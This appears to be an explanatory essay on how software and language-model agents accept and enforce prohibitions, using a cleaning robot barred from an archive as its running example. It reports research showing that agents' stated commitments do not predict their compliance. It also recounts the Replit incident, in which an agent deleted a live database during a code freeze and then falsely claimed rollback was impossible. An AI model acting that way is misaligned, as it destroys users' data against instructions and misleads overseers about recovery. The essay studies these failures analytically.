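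The statements also did not reflect differences that an operator would care about. The persona and memories cut Gemma's violations by about two thirds but had no detectable effect on the other two models, and all three expressed strong commitment with or without them. Replacing Gemma with GLM while keeping everything else the same raised the violation rate by 3.3 percentage points, but an operator who repeated the question would have received the same assurance.

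How far this result applies to stated acceptance in general depends on the question the agents were asked. No agent expressed weak commitment, so Kang and colleagues could not compare stronger promises with weaker ones. As they acknowledge, their gap between words and conduct is therefore just the violation rate. The question was also generic, and they suggest that asking an agent to recall the specific policy for a scenario might have produced more informative answers, but they did not test this. The violation rates reflect choices made after the challenge, so they do not distinguish agents that gave way from agents that had chosen wrongly to begin with. The study also relies on one benchmark, a multiple-choice format and a single judge model, which may have scored some models' answers more leniently than others'.

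### Restating a rule and misapplying it

An agent that claims to accept a rule and then breaks it may have reached the right decision but done something else, or may have reached the wrong decision. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, separated these two failures in language-model agents playing Texas Hold'em poker, where a simple rule gives a reference answer for every decision.

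The rule compares a hand's equity with the pot odds. Equity is the hand's estimated chance of winning, which Wang calculated by simulation. The pot odds are the cost of staying in divided by what the pot will hold once the player has paid. If it costs 10 chips to stay in and the pot already holds 50, the pot odds are 10/60, or about 0.17. A player should fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call (pay to stay in).

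In Wang's main experiment, four agents running on the same model played at one table with different prompts, one of which contained a version of the rule. If knowing the rule were enough, the agent with that prompt should have played best. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the agent with the rule matched the reference in 54.6% of decisions, compared with 53.1% for a minimal prompt and 61.0% for a prompt that asked for step-by-step thinking without giving the rule. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the rule prompt did worst of the four, at 49.3%. With DeepSeek-Reasoner it did best, at 59.9%, but the differences between prompts on that model were within the range of chance.

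This comparison is flawed and may understate how well the rule prompt worked. The prompt's instruction was to "call or raise" whenever equity exceeded the pot odds, but the scoring required a raise once the gap was more than about 0.05, so an agent that called with a strong hand followed its instructions and still lost the point. The rule prompt also required an answer without written reasoning, while the step-by-step prompt encouraged written reasoning.

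Wang's second experiment avoids both problems. The agent had to write four labeled lines before acting: its estimate of the equity, the pot odds, the rule and its decision. The rule in this prompt matched the scoring. Claude Haiku 4.5 departed from the reference in 731 of 1,928 usable decisions, and Wang could trace the cause in 653 of them. The agent had badly misjudged the equity in 38% of those, and another 29% were close decisions. In the remaining 33%, the decision contradicted the rule and the numbers that the agent had just written down. In one case, the agent gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167 and copied the rule, which clearly required a raise, but it called because of the hand's "marginal strength".

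This agent had already stated the rule correctly, so repeating it could not have helped. Ordering the agent to apply the rule mechanically and add no qualifications cut the share of decisions in which it misapplied the rule from 13.9% to 6.8%, and raised agreement with the reference from 60.6% to 68.8%. Misapplication was a much smaller problem in DeepSeek-Reasoner, where it explained only 8% of the errors that Wang could classify, while poor estimates explained about half.

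Once the agents had stated a decision, they almost always carried it out. The action contradicted the stated decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner. Wang also shows that a program that guessed the decision from the wording of the agent's reasoning put the rate far too high, at 22% to 26% for the Claude and Gemini models, largely because the reasoning mentioned several possible moves before settling on one.

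This fits what Kang and colleagues found. When an agent makes a general promise before it has seen the situation, it still has to work out how the rule applies. A specific decision stated just before the action predicts the action well because the agent has already worked this out. But it gives the security officer little advance assurance, since the robot is already at the archive door by then.

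The poker rule is an imperfect stand-in for a prohibition, because it prescribes a move in every situation and a wrong move in a simulated game harms nobody. When Claude Haiku 4.5 misapplied the rule, it chose a more passive move than the rule required in 99.5% of cases. An agent with the same tendency elsewhere would neglect duties to act more often than it broke bans on acting, but the experiment does not show whether the tendency extends beyond poker.

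### The Replit code freeze

In July 2025, a language-model agent broke a temporary prohibition outside any experiment. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was testing Replit's agent, which writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. He had declared a "code and action freeze", a period in which nobody was to change the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that during the freeze the agent deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

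In the three-part format for norms, the freeze would look something like this:

```
norm(declared(freeze), lifted(freeze),
     prohibition(change(live_system)))
```

The freeze was clearly still in force, since Lemkin had declared it and had not lifted it. The agent had also received the norm. According to SaaStr's own account, it kept changing code despite repeated explicit instructions, including eleven warnings in capital letters.

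When Lemkin questioned it afterwards, the agent replied that it had run unauthorized commands, had panicked when database queries came back empty, and had violated instructions not to proceed without human approval. These replies show that the model could state the rule after the event. They are poor evidence of why it broke the rule, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is accurate. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. This was false, and Lemkin then recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory documentation already described a rollback feature.

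Most of the details in Fortune's report come from Lemkin's posts on social media, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which serves real users, and called the deletion unacceptable. TechTarget dates Masad's response to 20 July, three days after Lemkin began reporting serious problems. The incident shows that an agent can receive a prohibition many times, and be able to recite it, without treating it as binding on its next command, though a single incident can't show how often agents ignore such instructions.

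Replit responded by changing what the agent could reach. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to the production database during development. Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, and that it was working on a mode that would let users plan with the agent without risk to their code. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, so changes made there do not directly modify live data. With that arrangement, the safety of live data depends much less on whether the agent accepts a freeze.

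### What carries over to programmed agents

The language-model results don't supply a failure rate for Meneguzzi and Luck's agents, because in their method accepting a prohibition starts a fixed procedure on the agent's plans. The interpreter runs that procedure whenever an accepted prohibition becomes active, however urgent the task and whoever is asking, and a programmer can read the code to see what it will do. Anagnou and Salge (2026) draw the same contrast in *In Search of Machine Normativity*. Research on normative multi-agent systems can presuppose a mechanism for handling norms because the experimenter builds it into the agents, whereas researchers may not know the mechanism in a language model. Anagnou and Salge add that some researchers now give language-model agents explicit representations of norms, or a second model that checks the agent's responses against social expectations.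 A designer then knows what the added part contains, but still has to test how the model responds to it.

Wang's categories of error help show which errors a fixed procedure prevents. A program that compares 0.42 with 0.167 gets the same answer every time, and no notion of marginal strength can override that answer. Unless the code has a bug, a programmed agent will not state a rule and then draw the opposite conclusion. But the fixed procedure does not protect it against bad inputs, such as the clerk's late log entry. Bad inputs caused about half of DeepSeek-Reasoner's errors.

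A robot's words and conduct can still differ when the security officer can't see inside it. Suppose the cleaning contractor owns the robot, and the officer's only evidence is a message saying it has accepted the archive ban. A contractor could write a program that sends this reply to every norm it receives and stores none of them. Like Kang and colleagues' operator, the officer would then learn nothing from the answer, because it is always yes. To learn more, the officer would have to read the program or test the robot with documents in the archive and the door locked.

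Letting an agent weigh its norms also removes some of the certainty. The robot with a ban of strength 0.45 still wanted to enter the archive, and R781 gave up a built-in prohibition after one order. A designer with access to the weights and beliefs could have calculated both results in advance, but nobody could have calculated what the agent that deleted Lemkin's database would do.

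## How an accepted prohibition changes an agent's plans

Once the robot has accepted the archive ban, Meneguzzi and Luck's 2009 method works on the plans from which it chooses. When the ban comes into force, the robot abandons any intention that would break it and takes the offending plans out of its library. When the ban ends, it puts them back. For a ban on an action, the procedure runs roughly like this:

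```
on accepting norm(Activation, Expiration, prohibition(Action)):
    if Expiration is already true:
        do nothing
    else if Activation is already true:
        suppress(Action, Expiration)
    else:
        add a plan: when Activation becomes true,
                    suppress(Action, Expiration)

suppress(Action, Expiration):
    for each intention that includes Action:
        drop the intention
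    for each plan in the library that includes Action:
        record the plan as suppressed because of Action
        remove the plan from the library
    add a plan: when Expiration becomes true, restore(Action)

restore(Action):
    for each plan recorded as suppressed because of Action:
        return the plan to the library
        delete the record
```

To detect when the ban begins, the robot adds to its library an ordinary plan that the activation condition triggers. News of a delivery therefore reaches the suppression procedure through the same event queue as news of dust in the lobby.

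Line 13 of Meneguzzi and Luck's Algorithm 4 should test whether a plan in the library includes the forbidden action, but the published pseudocode mistakenly tests the intention. Their text makes clear that they mean the plan. An agent that followed the line as printed would keep or remove each plan regardless of what the plan does.

### A ban on entering the archive

Suppose the robot's library holds five plans. The word after each @ sign is a label the program can use to refer to that plan.

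```
@clean      +!clean(Room) : dirty(Room) & battery(charged)
               <- !at(Room); vacuum(Room).
@archive    +!at(archive)
               <- go_to(archive_door); enter(archive).
@lobby      +!at(lobby)
               <- go_to(lobby_door); enter(lobby).
@bags_near  +!restock
               <- go_to(archive_door); enter(archive); pick_up(bags).
@bags_far   +!restock
               <- go_to(basement_door); enter(basement); pick_up(bags).
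```

The building keeps vacuum bags in both the archive and the basement, and the robot prefers the archive because it is nearer.

At 9:00 the robot accepts the ban on `enter(archive)`. No documents have arrived, so it only adds the activation plan. At 10:00 a crate arrives while the robot is on its way to the archive for bags, with `enter(archive)` and `pick_up(bags)` still to do. The robot drops this errand, searches its plan library for `enter(archive)`, and finds it in two plans.

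| Plan | Before 10:00 | During the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| `clean` | In library | In library | In library |
| `archive` | In library | Removed and recorded | Restored |
| `lobby` | In library | In library | In library |
| `bags_near` | In library | Removed and recorded | Restored |
| `bags_far` | In library | In library | In library |

At 10:30 a sensor reports dust in the archive. The search left the `clean` plan in the library because `enter(archive)` does not occur in it, so the robot adopts the plan. Its first line sets the subgoal `at(archive)`, but the library no longer has a plan for that. The attempt fails and the robot stays in the corridor. At 11:00 someone asks the robot to restock. Only `bags_far` is left, so the robot goes to the basement for the other supply without being told to.

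A courier removes the documents at 16:00, and the robot restores both plans. The errand it dropped at 10:00 does not come back, because the procedure restores plans but not intentions. If the interpreter tries plans in the order the library lists them, the robot also has to put each plan back in its old position. Otherwise `bags_near` may end up below `bags_far`, and the robot will keep walking to the basement after the ban ends.

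### How an agent inspects its own plans

A standard AgentSpeak agent chooses among its plans but cannot examine or change them, so Meneguzzi and Luck extended the interpreter with operations that act on the agent's own plans and intentions. Jason, a widely used AgentSpeak interpreter, now has similar operations built in. For example, `.relevant_plans` finds the plans that respond to a given trigger, and `.remove_plan` deletes plans by label.

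These built-in operations don't fully support a ban on an action, because they select plans by trigger and intentions by goal. Searching by trigger finds every plan for `restock`, including the harmless one, so the program has to check the body of each plan for `enter(archive)`. Similarly, using Jason's `.drop_intention` to drop every intention to restock would also cancel a permitted trip to the basement.

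Jason also gives designers alternatives to dropping an intention. One operation aborts a goal and counts it as a failure, and another suspends an intention until something resumes it. If the robot's program includes a plan for retrying, a failure at 10:00 could have made it try `bags_far` at once. Suspending the intention would have kept the errand for later, but the robot would have resumed at 16:00 with `enter(archive)` as its next step, wherever it was in the building.

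Meneguzzi and Luck's implementation suppresses a plan by removing it from the plan library, so the record of suppressed plans may hold the only working copy. If that record were lost, the robot would be unable to enter the archive after the ban, but it would break no rule. A restart during the ban is more dangerous. If the robot reloads its original program, it has all five plans again and can enter the archive unless it also reloads the norm and checks whether the ban is in force.

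### What the procedure can guarantee

Suppose suppression has finished and the ban is still in force. Neither the robot's intentions nor the plans in its library include `enter(archive)`. The robot acts only by carrying out a step of an intention, and any new step has to come from a plan in the library. Until the library changes, no new intention can include the forbidden action, so the robot will not perform it.

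This is a much stronger assurance than the commitment to a policy that Kang and colleagues' language models expressed, but it depends on three assumptions.

Every action must come from a plan in the library. If the robot's wheels also respond to a collision-avoidance program or a technician's remote control, the robot can end up in the archive without choosing a plan that leads there.

The forbidden action must also have a single name that the search can recognize. If another programmer wrote `enter(room_14)` for the same door, a search for `enter(archive)` will miss it. (Bans on states, and actions with effects that their names don't reveal, are harder still.)

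Finally, the guarantee holds only if the robot receives no new plans after the search. AgentSpeak agents can teach one another plans, and Jason's documentation describes how to remove a plan that another agent has sent. Suppose a second cleaning robot shares a restocking plan at noon that also goes through the archive. The first robot searched its library at 10:00 and will not search it again, so it will not catch the new plan. Meneguzzi and Luck's method can also violate this condition, because it meets obligations by adding plans. A designer could extend the guarantee to plans learned later by having the robot check each new plan against every ban in force before adding it.

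### When one plan covers every room

The five-plan library suits the procedure because it has a separate plan for getting into each room. A programmer would more naturally write one plan for all of them:

```
@any_room  +!at(Room) <- go_to(door(Room)); enter(Room).
```

This plan includes the forbidden action only when `Room` is the archive. If the robot removes the plan, it can't clean anywhere until the documents leave. If it keeps the plan, the ban doesn't stop it from cleaning the archive.

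Meneguzzi and Luck later acknowledged this weakness. In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015), they and three co-authors describe the 2009 norms as very coarse because a norm could refer only to very specific instances of a plan or to all of them, which they call a serious obstacle to wide adoption. Their replacement, ν-BDI, leaves the plan library unchanged. It fills in a plan's variables in every way the situation allows, simulates each resulting version step by step, and checks whether it would break a norm.

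Their example is a flood-response plan with three steps: isolate the high-risk area, evacuate its people to a second area, and send emergency services from a third. When area 1 floods and areas 2 to 5 are available, the plan's conditions allow six combinations of areas. One norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area, and isolating area 1 causes area 2 to be classed as unsafe. Three of the combinations therefore break the norm at the second step, because they evacuate people to area 2. The other three evacuate people to area 3 or 4 and comply.

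The 2009 method would have trouble with this plan. When the agent chooses the plan, the ban on area 2 is not yet in force, so the method has no reason to suppress it. The first step activates the ban, and the agent then has to stop the evacuation before the second step. If it stops in time, it removes the whole plan, including the three acceptable versions. ν-BDI can foresee the violation before the agent commits to the plan, because its simulation includes the effect of isolating area 1.

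In normal use, ν-BDI counts a predicted violation as a cost that a plan's benefits can outweigh. Meneguzzi and colleagues note that a designer can also set the weights so that the agent rejects any version of a plan with a foreseeable violation. This strict setting serves the same purpose as suppression without disabling lawful uses of the plan. However, it requires more information, because the designer has to describe what each action does. The simulation also assumes that every action succeeds.

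### The delay between activation and suppression

The guarantee starts when suppression finishes, which is after the ban comes into force. In each pass through its loop, the interpreter handles an event before it executes a step of an intention. In Vieira and colleagues' formal account of AgentSpeak, it selects that intention separately, so the one it executes need not be the one it has just added. *Reducing complexity of autonomous control agents for verifiability* (2016) describes Jason as handling one event and executing one action per pass.

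Suppose the robot is at the archive door at 10:00, about to go in for bags. Its event queue contains a report of dust in the lobby, followed by the delivery of the documents. In the first cycle, the robot handles the dust report and adopts a plan to clean the lobby. It then executes a step of one of its intentions. If that intention is the bag errand, the step is `enter(archive)`. The robot has already recorded the delivery as a belief but not yet reacted to it.

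An empty queue might not have helped. The robot would have handled the delivery in the first cycle and added suppression to its intentions, alongside the errand. The next turn could still have gone to the errand, because Jason by default rotates through intentions and executes one element of a plan at each turn.

If the robot handles events in order of arrival, it can execute one action for each event ahead of the delivery, so three earlier events allow three actions before it handles the delivery. A designer can also configure Jason to advance up to five intentions per cycle, which makes better use of the robot's time but raises the maximum to fifteen actions.

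Suppression can cause a longer-lasting error if the interpreter switches to other intentions partway through. If a new request for bags arrives after the robot drops its errand but before it removes `bags_near` from the library, the robot adopts `bags_near` again. When an interpreter selects a plan, it copies the plan into the set of intentions, so removing the original from the library does not affect the copy. The robot has already checked its intentions and will not check them again, so it can walk into the archive several minutes after suppression has ended.

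Removing the plans before dropping the intentions would prevent this, because no new offending intention could form once the plans were gone. The existing errand would run slightly longer, but a designer could avoid that by checking the intentions both before and after removing the plans.

The delay matters more when the agent can do more in one step. A cleaning robot takes far longer to cross a corridor than to run a few reasoning cycles, so it could enter a forbidden room during the delay only if it were already almost at the door. An agent that manages a database might be able to delete it with a single command.

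### Giving the ban priority

The most direct fix is to have the interpreter always select norm-related events before other events, and the intention to suppress plans before other intentions, so that they no longer delay the ban. The robot at the door would process the ban's delivery and begin suppressing plans in the same cycle, before taking another step of its errand.

Priority gets suppression started, but a designer may also want to keep other intentions from running until it finishes. Jason lets a programmer mark a plan as atomic, so that once the agent selects it, no other intention runs until the plan is complete. If the suppression plan were atomic, no request for bags could come between dropping the errand and removing `bags_near`.

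According to Jason's documentation, atomic plans can make an agent less responsive, particularly if they take a long time. Searching a library of five plans is quick, so the delay here is small. Other atomic plans pose a larger risk. If a programmer has marked the bag errand as atomic, perhaps to stop the robot from wandering off halfway through, suppression can't begin until the robot has gone into the archive and picked up the bags.

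Neither measure helps if the news of the delivery is late, as when the clerk logged the crate ten minutes after it arrived, or if the action has already begun. Both are also harder to reason about when the agent senses, deliberates and acts at the same time, which Jason allows as an alternative to the usual sequence. The agent may then execute a step while it is still interpreting the latest event.

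*Run-Time Norm Compliance in BDI Agents* (Lee, Padget and colleagues, 2014) instead proposes building the check into the interpreter, using an extension of Jason called N-Jason. When an N-Jason agent perceives a prohibition, it adds the forbidden event to a list while updating its beliefs. Later in the same cycle, it consults the list when deciding which intentions to schedule, so it doesn't have to wait for a suppression plan to run.

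N-Jason still schedules a forbidden intention if it has a higher priority than the prohibition, so an urgent enough errand would take the robot into the archive. It also compares intentions with forbidden events but doesn't search their remaining steps for a forbidden action, so the designer might have to forbid the goal `restock`, which would rule out the basement too.

*Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) instead lets a plan contain its own reactions to events. When the agent handles a change in its beliefs, it looks for a matching reaction in each current intention and places any it finds ahead of that intention's remaining steps. A restocking plan could include a reaction to deliveries that makes the robot turn back, which it would do before `enter(archive)`. The delivery would still wait behind earlier events, since the agent handles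 one event per cycle.

A designer can avoid that wait by checking the robot's beliefs immediately before the action. The robot updates its beliefs when it senses a change, and only its reaction to the change has to queue. Suppose the two plans that include `enter(archive)` set the subgoal `!go_in(archive)` instead, and this is the only plan for it:

```
@go_in[atomic]
+!go_in(archive)
    : not delivered(documents, archive) | removed(documents, archive)
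    <- enter(archive).
```

The vertical bar means "or". If the robot believes that documents have arrived and have not left, the plan does not apply and the robot stays out, even if it has not yet handled the delivery event. In a related technique, Winikoff and colleagues replace each occurrence of a forbidden action with a subgoal that represents the norm. When the agent reaches that subgoal, it decides how to respond to the norm.

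This check is simpler than suppression and reacts sooner, but it gives up some of the flexibility that led designers to state norms explicitly. Someone has to find every occurrence of the action and edit the plans before the robot starts. If the security officer bans the robot from the laboratory next month, a programmer has to edit them again. The 2009 method handles a new ban without these edits if its search recognizes the forbidden action.

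### The evidence for plan suppression

Meneguzzi and Luck built a working implementation in AgentSpeak and illustrated it with examples, showing that an agent can change its own plans in response to a norm it receives while running. Standard agent languages of the time did not support this. They report no measured compliance rate, so their paper gives no estimate of how often an agent with a full event queue would act before suppression finished, or how often the search would miss an action in a large library written by several people.

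A compliance rate from a handful of examples would not have meant much, because a fixed procedure gives the same result every time under the same conditions. It would be more useful to activate a ban at random moments while the agent is busy, count the forbidden actions that follow, and compare the default scheduling with priority and atomic execution.

The work on later systems does not include that test either. Meneguzzi and colleagues ran ν-BDI on a hypothetical evacuation, mainly to see whether checking norms took too much computing time, and they conclude that it does not. Lee and colleagues present N-Jason's algorithms without an experiment. So far, the case for plan suppression rests on reasoning about the procedure and depends on the assumptions behind that reasoning.

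### Filtering plans in agents that use language models

Researchers have since proposed norm checks on the plans of agents that combine BDI reasoning with a language model. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (Dam, Mahala and colleagues, December 2025) describes BDIM-SE, a design for agents that write and test software alongside human developers. The M stands for memory and the SE for software engineering. The agent has a library of AgentSpeak plans, which can call a language model, for instance to judge whether a task is feasible or to write code.

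The design checks norms at three points. The agent rejects or revises goals that would violate a norm, filters out plans that would violate one, and monitors its actions for violations that got through. Dam and colleagues illustrate the filter with an agent that has to add user authentication to a program. One candidate plan hard-codes API keys, writing secret access codes into the program where anyone who can read it can find them. A norm forbids this, so the agent discards that plan and selects another.

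The filter acts when the agent chooses a plan, so the design does not need to remove anything from the library and restore it later. It still has to recognize which plans break the norm, and here the language model makes the job harder. In the sample plan that Dam and colleagues give for developing a feature, the central steps are roughly these:

```
ask_LLM(Prompt, GeneratedCode);
save_code_to_file(FilePath, GeneratedCode);
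```

These lines don't refer to API keys. Whether the plan hard-codes one depends on code that the language model hasn't written yet when the agent chooses a plan, so a search of the plan library would find nothing wrong. The agent has taken every action from a listed plan, as the guarantee for the 2009 method requires, but the plan doesn't specify what the agent will save to the file.

Dam and colleagues allow for this by having the norm-checking component examine the language model's output as well. This differs from matching `enter(archive)` against the steps of a plan, because the component has to read unfamiliar code and decide whether a string is a secret key, a test value or something else. If a second language model makes that decision, its errors affect the agent's compliance rate.

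Even the symbolic part depends on exact names. The sample agent stores its project's address under `project_url`, but the plan for preparing the project checks for `project_repo`, so as printed the plan would never apply. The mismatch is harmless in an illustration, but a prohibition with the wrong name would also fail silently, and the agent would keep selecting the forbidden plan.

Dam and colleagues have implemented the agent's core, with its beliefs, goals, plans, memory and language model. They leave the normative reasoning and the experiments to measure its effect for future work, so there are no results yet on how many hard-coded keys the filter would catch.

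## What removing plans fails to prevent

Plan suppression identifies prohibited actions by name. While the archive ban is in force, none of the robot's remaining plans contains `enter(archive)`, so the robot will not perform that action. But the security officer probably cares more about whether the robot's camera is in the same room as the documents, and a robot can reach that state through actions whose names don't indicate it.

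### Why a state is harder to search for

Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*, give an example from air travel. A software agent is travelling from Aberdeen to Paris and must not be in London on the way. Its plan for flying has two steps, written with variables:

```
fly(X, Y):  goto(X, Z), then goto(Z, Y)
            if there are connections from X to Z and from Z to Y
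```

The plan never mentions London. If the connection runs through London, `Z` becomes London and the agent breaks the ban with its first step. To predict this, the agent has to fill in the variables and know that `goto(X, Z)` takes it to `Z`.

Oren and Meneguzzi's model contains that knowledge because it lists what each action makes true and what it makes false. Most BDI interpreters have no such list. Meneguzzi and colleagues explain that designers usually treat the interpreter as separate from its environment. The agent sends out an action, and the programmer presumably knew what effect it would have.

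Winikoff and colleagues reported in 2026 that without declared effects, an agent can't look ahead to the state a plan will produce. For future work, they suggest either adding look-ahead planning to the platform or attaching to each goal a summary of the effects its plans might have. The summaries may be enough in some cases, but both repairs require someone to declare what the actions do.

Look-ahead also takes computing time. According to *Planning in a Normative System*, building plans from first principles already takes more computation than choosing them from a library, and working out which norms those plans would break is much harder. Meneguzzi and colleagues' ν-BDI limits the computation by simulating only plans already in the library, and only as far as their last step. A plan that ends with the robot in a lift that opens into the archive would pass, because the simulation stops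 before the doors open.

### Banning the action that leads to the state

Winikoff and colleagues avoid this work by banning the robot from entering the archive instead of banning it from being there. The two bans have the same effect as long as the robot can end up in the archive only by entering it while the ban is in force.

Suppose a technician switches the robot off, carries it to a workbench in the archive, and switches it on again. The robot has not performed `enter(archive)`, so it has complied with the ban on that action, but its camera is now filming the documents. Such a ban can also be too strict. For example, a ban on boarding a train without a ticket would turn away passengers who plan to buy one on board, which some railways allow.

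Sometimes the rule-maker cares about the action itself. Meneguzzi and colleagues give the example of opiates. A person who takes heroin breaks the law and a patient who takes prescribed morphine does not, although both end up under the influence of an opiate. A ban on that state would wrongly apply to the patient. For the archive, though, the harm lies in the state, and a ban on one action still allows every other action with the same result.

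Meneguzzi and colleagues suggest that software could close that gap by recognizing an action by its effects, so that any action that ends with the robot in the archive would count as entering it. Their own software instead checks plans for the action's name, which is simpler and reasonable when the agent knows its own plans. Recognizing actions by their effects would again require a declaration for every action.

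### Side effects that nobody declared

Suppose the officer adds another norm: the archive door must not be unlocked while classified documents are inside. The robot's monthly duties include testing the fire alarm.

```
@alarm  +!test(alarm) <- go_to(panel); press(test_button).
```

Pressing the alarm's test button releases every electronic lock on the floor, as a real fire would. A search for `unlock(archive_door)` finds nothing in the plan to press it, so the robot keeps the plan and unlocks the archive at the next test. Simulating the plan would not reveal this if the programmer had declared only that pressing the button makes `tested(alarm)` true.

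The simulation rejects three of the six versions of Meneguzzi and colleagues' flood-response plan only because the designer declared that isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe. Without that declaration, the ban would never have come into force in the simulation, and all six versions would have passed.

The programmer can fix this by declaring the missing effect, but that requires knowing how the building's locks are wired and updating the declaration when someone rewires them. Winikoff and colleagues consider such information a significant extra requirement, and doubt that it would be worth providing just to automate the search for places where an agent's plans might break a norm. The work seems manageable for a robot with twenty actions in one building, but it is hopeless for an agent that can run any command on a computer, because nobody could list everything those commands might do.

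### Two plans that are harmless separately

The archive has a small vestibule with an outer door to the corridor and an inner door to the archive itself. The officer forbids having both open at once, so that nobody in the corridor can see in. The robot operates the doors by radio and has these two plans:

```
@bin  +!empty(bin)    <- open(outer); tip_out(bin); close(outer).
@air  +!air(archive)  <- open(inner); run(fan); close(inner).
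```

Each plan opens one door and closes it, so neither breaks the rule by itself. But by default Jason rotates through an agent's intentions, so the robot may open the outer door for the bin and then the inner door for the fan. Two plans of three steps each can be interleaved in 20 ways, and both doors are open at some point in 18 of them. In the other two, one errand finishes before the other starts.

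Suppression does not work well here, because removing either plan would prevent a harmless errand and keeping both permits the forbidden state. ν-BDI would catch some cases. Its simulation starts from the agent's current beliefs, so if the outer door is already open when the robot considers airing the archive, it predicts that both doors will be open. But if the robot adopts both errands while both doors are closed, each passes the check. Meneguzzi and colleagues assume that plans run one after another, and the violation arises only because these two plans overlap.

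A designer could have the robot check every possible order of steps, but the number of orders grows quickly. Three plans of three steps each can be interleaved in 1,680 ways. Marking both plans as atomic takes much less work and makes the robot finish one errand before it starts the other, but the robot then ignores everything else while the fan runs. The programmer could also add a check on the other door before each `open` step. Both repairs depend on someone having noticed that the two plans combine badly.

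### States that someone else brings about

No change to the robot's plans could prevent a porter from wedging the archive door open. Whether the robot has then broken a norm depends on whether the norm forbids the robot from opening the door or requires the door to be closed.

Meneguzzi and colleagues' formal definitions treat a ban on a state as a ban on holding the corresponding belief. If the robot rolls past and sees the open door, it acquires the belief and so violates the norm, even though the porter is to blame. It would not violate the norm if it never looked at the door. The definition suits their main purpose of judging the effects of an agent's own plans, but a building rule defined this way would favor robots that don't look.

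A better arrangement pairs the ban on opening the door with an obligation to close it, or to call the officer, whenever the robot finds it open. The robot then needs a plan for closing the door and a reason to go past it regularly. If it patrols every half hour, the door can stay open for up to half an hour. The obligation shortens the exposure but doesn't prevent someone in the corridor from reading what is inside before the robot arrives.

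### Already inside when the ban begins

Suppose the robot is vacuuming the archive at 10:00 when the crate arrives and the ban on `enter(archive)` comes into force. The robot drops any intention that still involves entering the archive, but its current intention has only `vacuum(archive)` left, so it carries on. When it finishes, it stays among the documents because the ban removed both plans that lead into the archive without adding one for leaving. At 11:00, someone asks it to restock, and its remaining plan takes it to the basement. The robot never performs the forbidden action during that hour, even though it is somewhere it should not be.

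A carelessly reworded ban can make matters worse. If it forbids passing through the archive door, the robot also loses any plan for leaving and stays inside until the courier removes the documents at 16:00.

A ban on being in the archive at least applies to a robot that is already inside, but ν-BDI's definitions would not reliably get it out. The robot violates the ban if it is still inside one step after the norm comes into force, so it has only one action in which to leave. If leaving takes two actions, such as driving to the door and then going through it, the robot violates the ban whichever plan it picks. The software then records a violation and stops checking that instance of the norm, because nothing the robot does later can undo the breach. After that, this ban gives the robot no reason to leave.

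The repair is again a paired obligation. When documents arrive, the robot acquires the goal of being outside the archive, and the programmer supplies plans for it:

```
@leave  +!outside(archive) : in(archive)
           <- go_to(archive_door); exit(archive).
@stay   +!outside(archive) : not in(archive)
           <- true.
```

The obligation needs a short deadline, perhaps one minute. If it ran until the documents left at 16:00, the robot could satisfy it by leaving at 15:59. The designer also has to accept that the robot will be in the room with the documents for part of that minute. To avoid that, the clerk would have to check that the archive was empty before bringing in the crate, and a norm addressed to the robot can't require the clerk to do so.

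### Tasks left half done

When a ban takes effect, the 2009 method drops offending intentions wherever they occur, which can leave a task unfinished. In the flood-response plan, if the agent had chosen area 2 as the destination, the ban would take effect as soon as the agent had isolated area 1. The agent would then drop the intention and remove the plan before evacuating anyone. In Meneguzzi and colleagues' example, two people called John and Mary would still be in the flooded area.

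The agent might not get the plan back, either. The ban expires when area 2 becomes safe, and in this model, sending emergency services to area 1 makes it safe. That is the third step of the plan the agent has just removed. The ban will never end unless the agent has another plan that includes this step or someone else makes area 2 safe.

A programmer can write a clean-up plan for interrupted tasks, but the clean-up needed depends on where the task stopped. A ten-step plan can stop at nine places between steps, and some of them may need different treatment. The agent could also avoid starting a plan that a ban will interrupt. In *The Goal after Tomorrow*, Pardo and Strasser study agents that revise their goals and plans as they go. They point out that executing even part of a plan can lead to a foreseeable norm violation, so they bring norms in at the planning stage. That would help with the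 flood, where the plan's own first step triggers the ban, but not when a courier arrives unannounced with a crate.

A task can also stop halfway because suppression has removed a plan that it depends on. Vacuuming raises dust, which sets off smoke detectors, so the robot has this plan for deep cleaning:

```
@deep  +!deep_clean(Room)
          <- switch_off(detector(Room)); !at(Room);
             vacuum(Room); switch_on(detector(Room)).
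```

The deep-cleaning plan does not contain `enter(archive)`, so the search does not remove it. At noon someone asks for a deep clean of the archive. The robot switches off the archive's smoke detector by radio and then tries to get into the room, but the plan for getting in has been removed, so the deep-cleaning plan fails before its last step. The robot has stayed out of the archive, as the officer wanted, but it has left the smoke detector off in a room that contains a crate of paper.

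Simulation might miss this as well. ν-BDI does not remove plans, but a subgoal can lack a usable plan for other reasons, such as a low battery. In Meneguzzi and colleagues' definition, the simulation skips such a subgoal and goes on to the next step. It would therefore predict that the robot switches the detector back on, whereas in an interpreter such as Jason the whole plan would fail.

Jason lets a programmer write a plan that runs when a goal fails:

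```
-!deep_clean(Room) <- switch_on(detector(Room)).
```

This takes one line, but the programmer has to think of it for every plan that leaves something switched off, open or wet. Alternatively, the robot could trace which plans depend on which subgoals. After removing its plan for getting into the archive, it would find that `deep` relies on that plan when the room is the archive. But if it then removed `deep` as well, it could no longer deep-clean any room in the building.

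### Removing too much

Over-blocking of this kind breaks no prohibition. A robot that never leaves its charger complies with every ban on entering a room, but it does no cleaning. If the archive ban stops the robot from cleaning the rest of the building, the manager has a good reason to switch the ban off, and it then no longer keeps the robot out of the archive.

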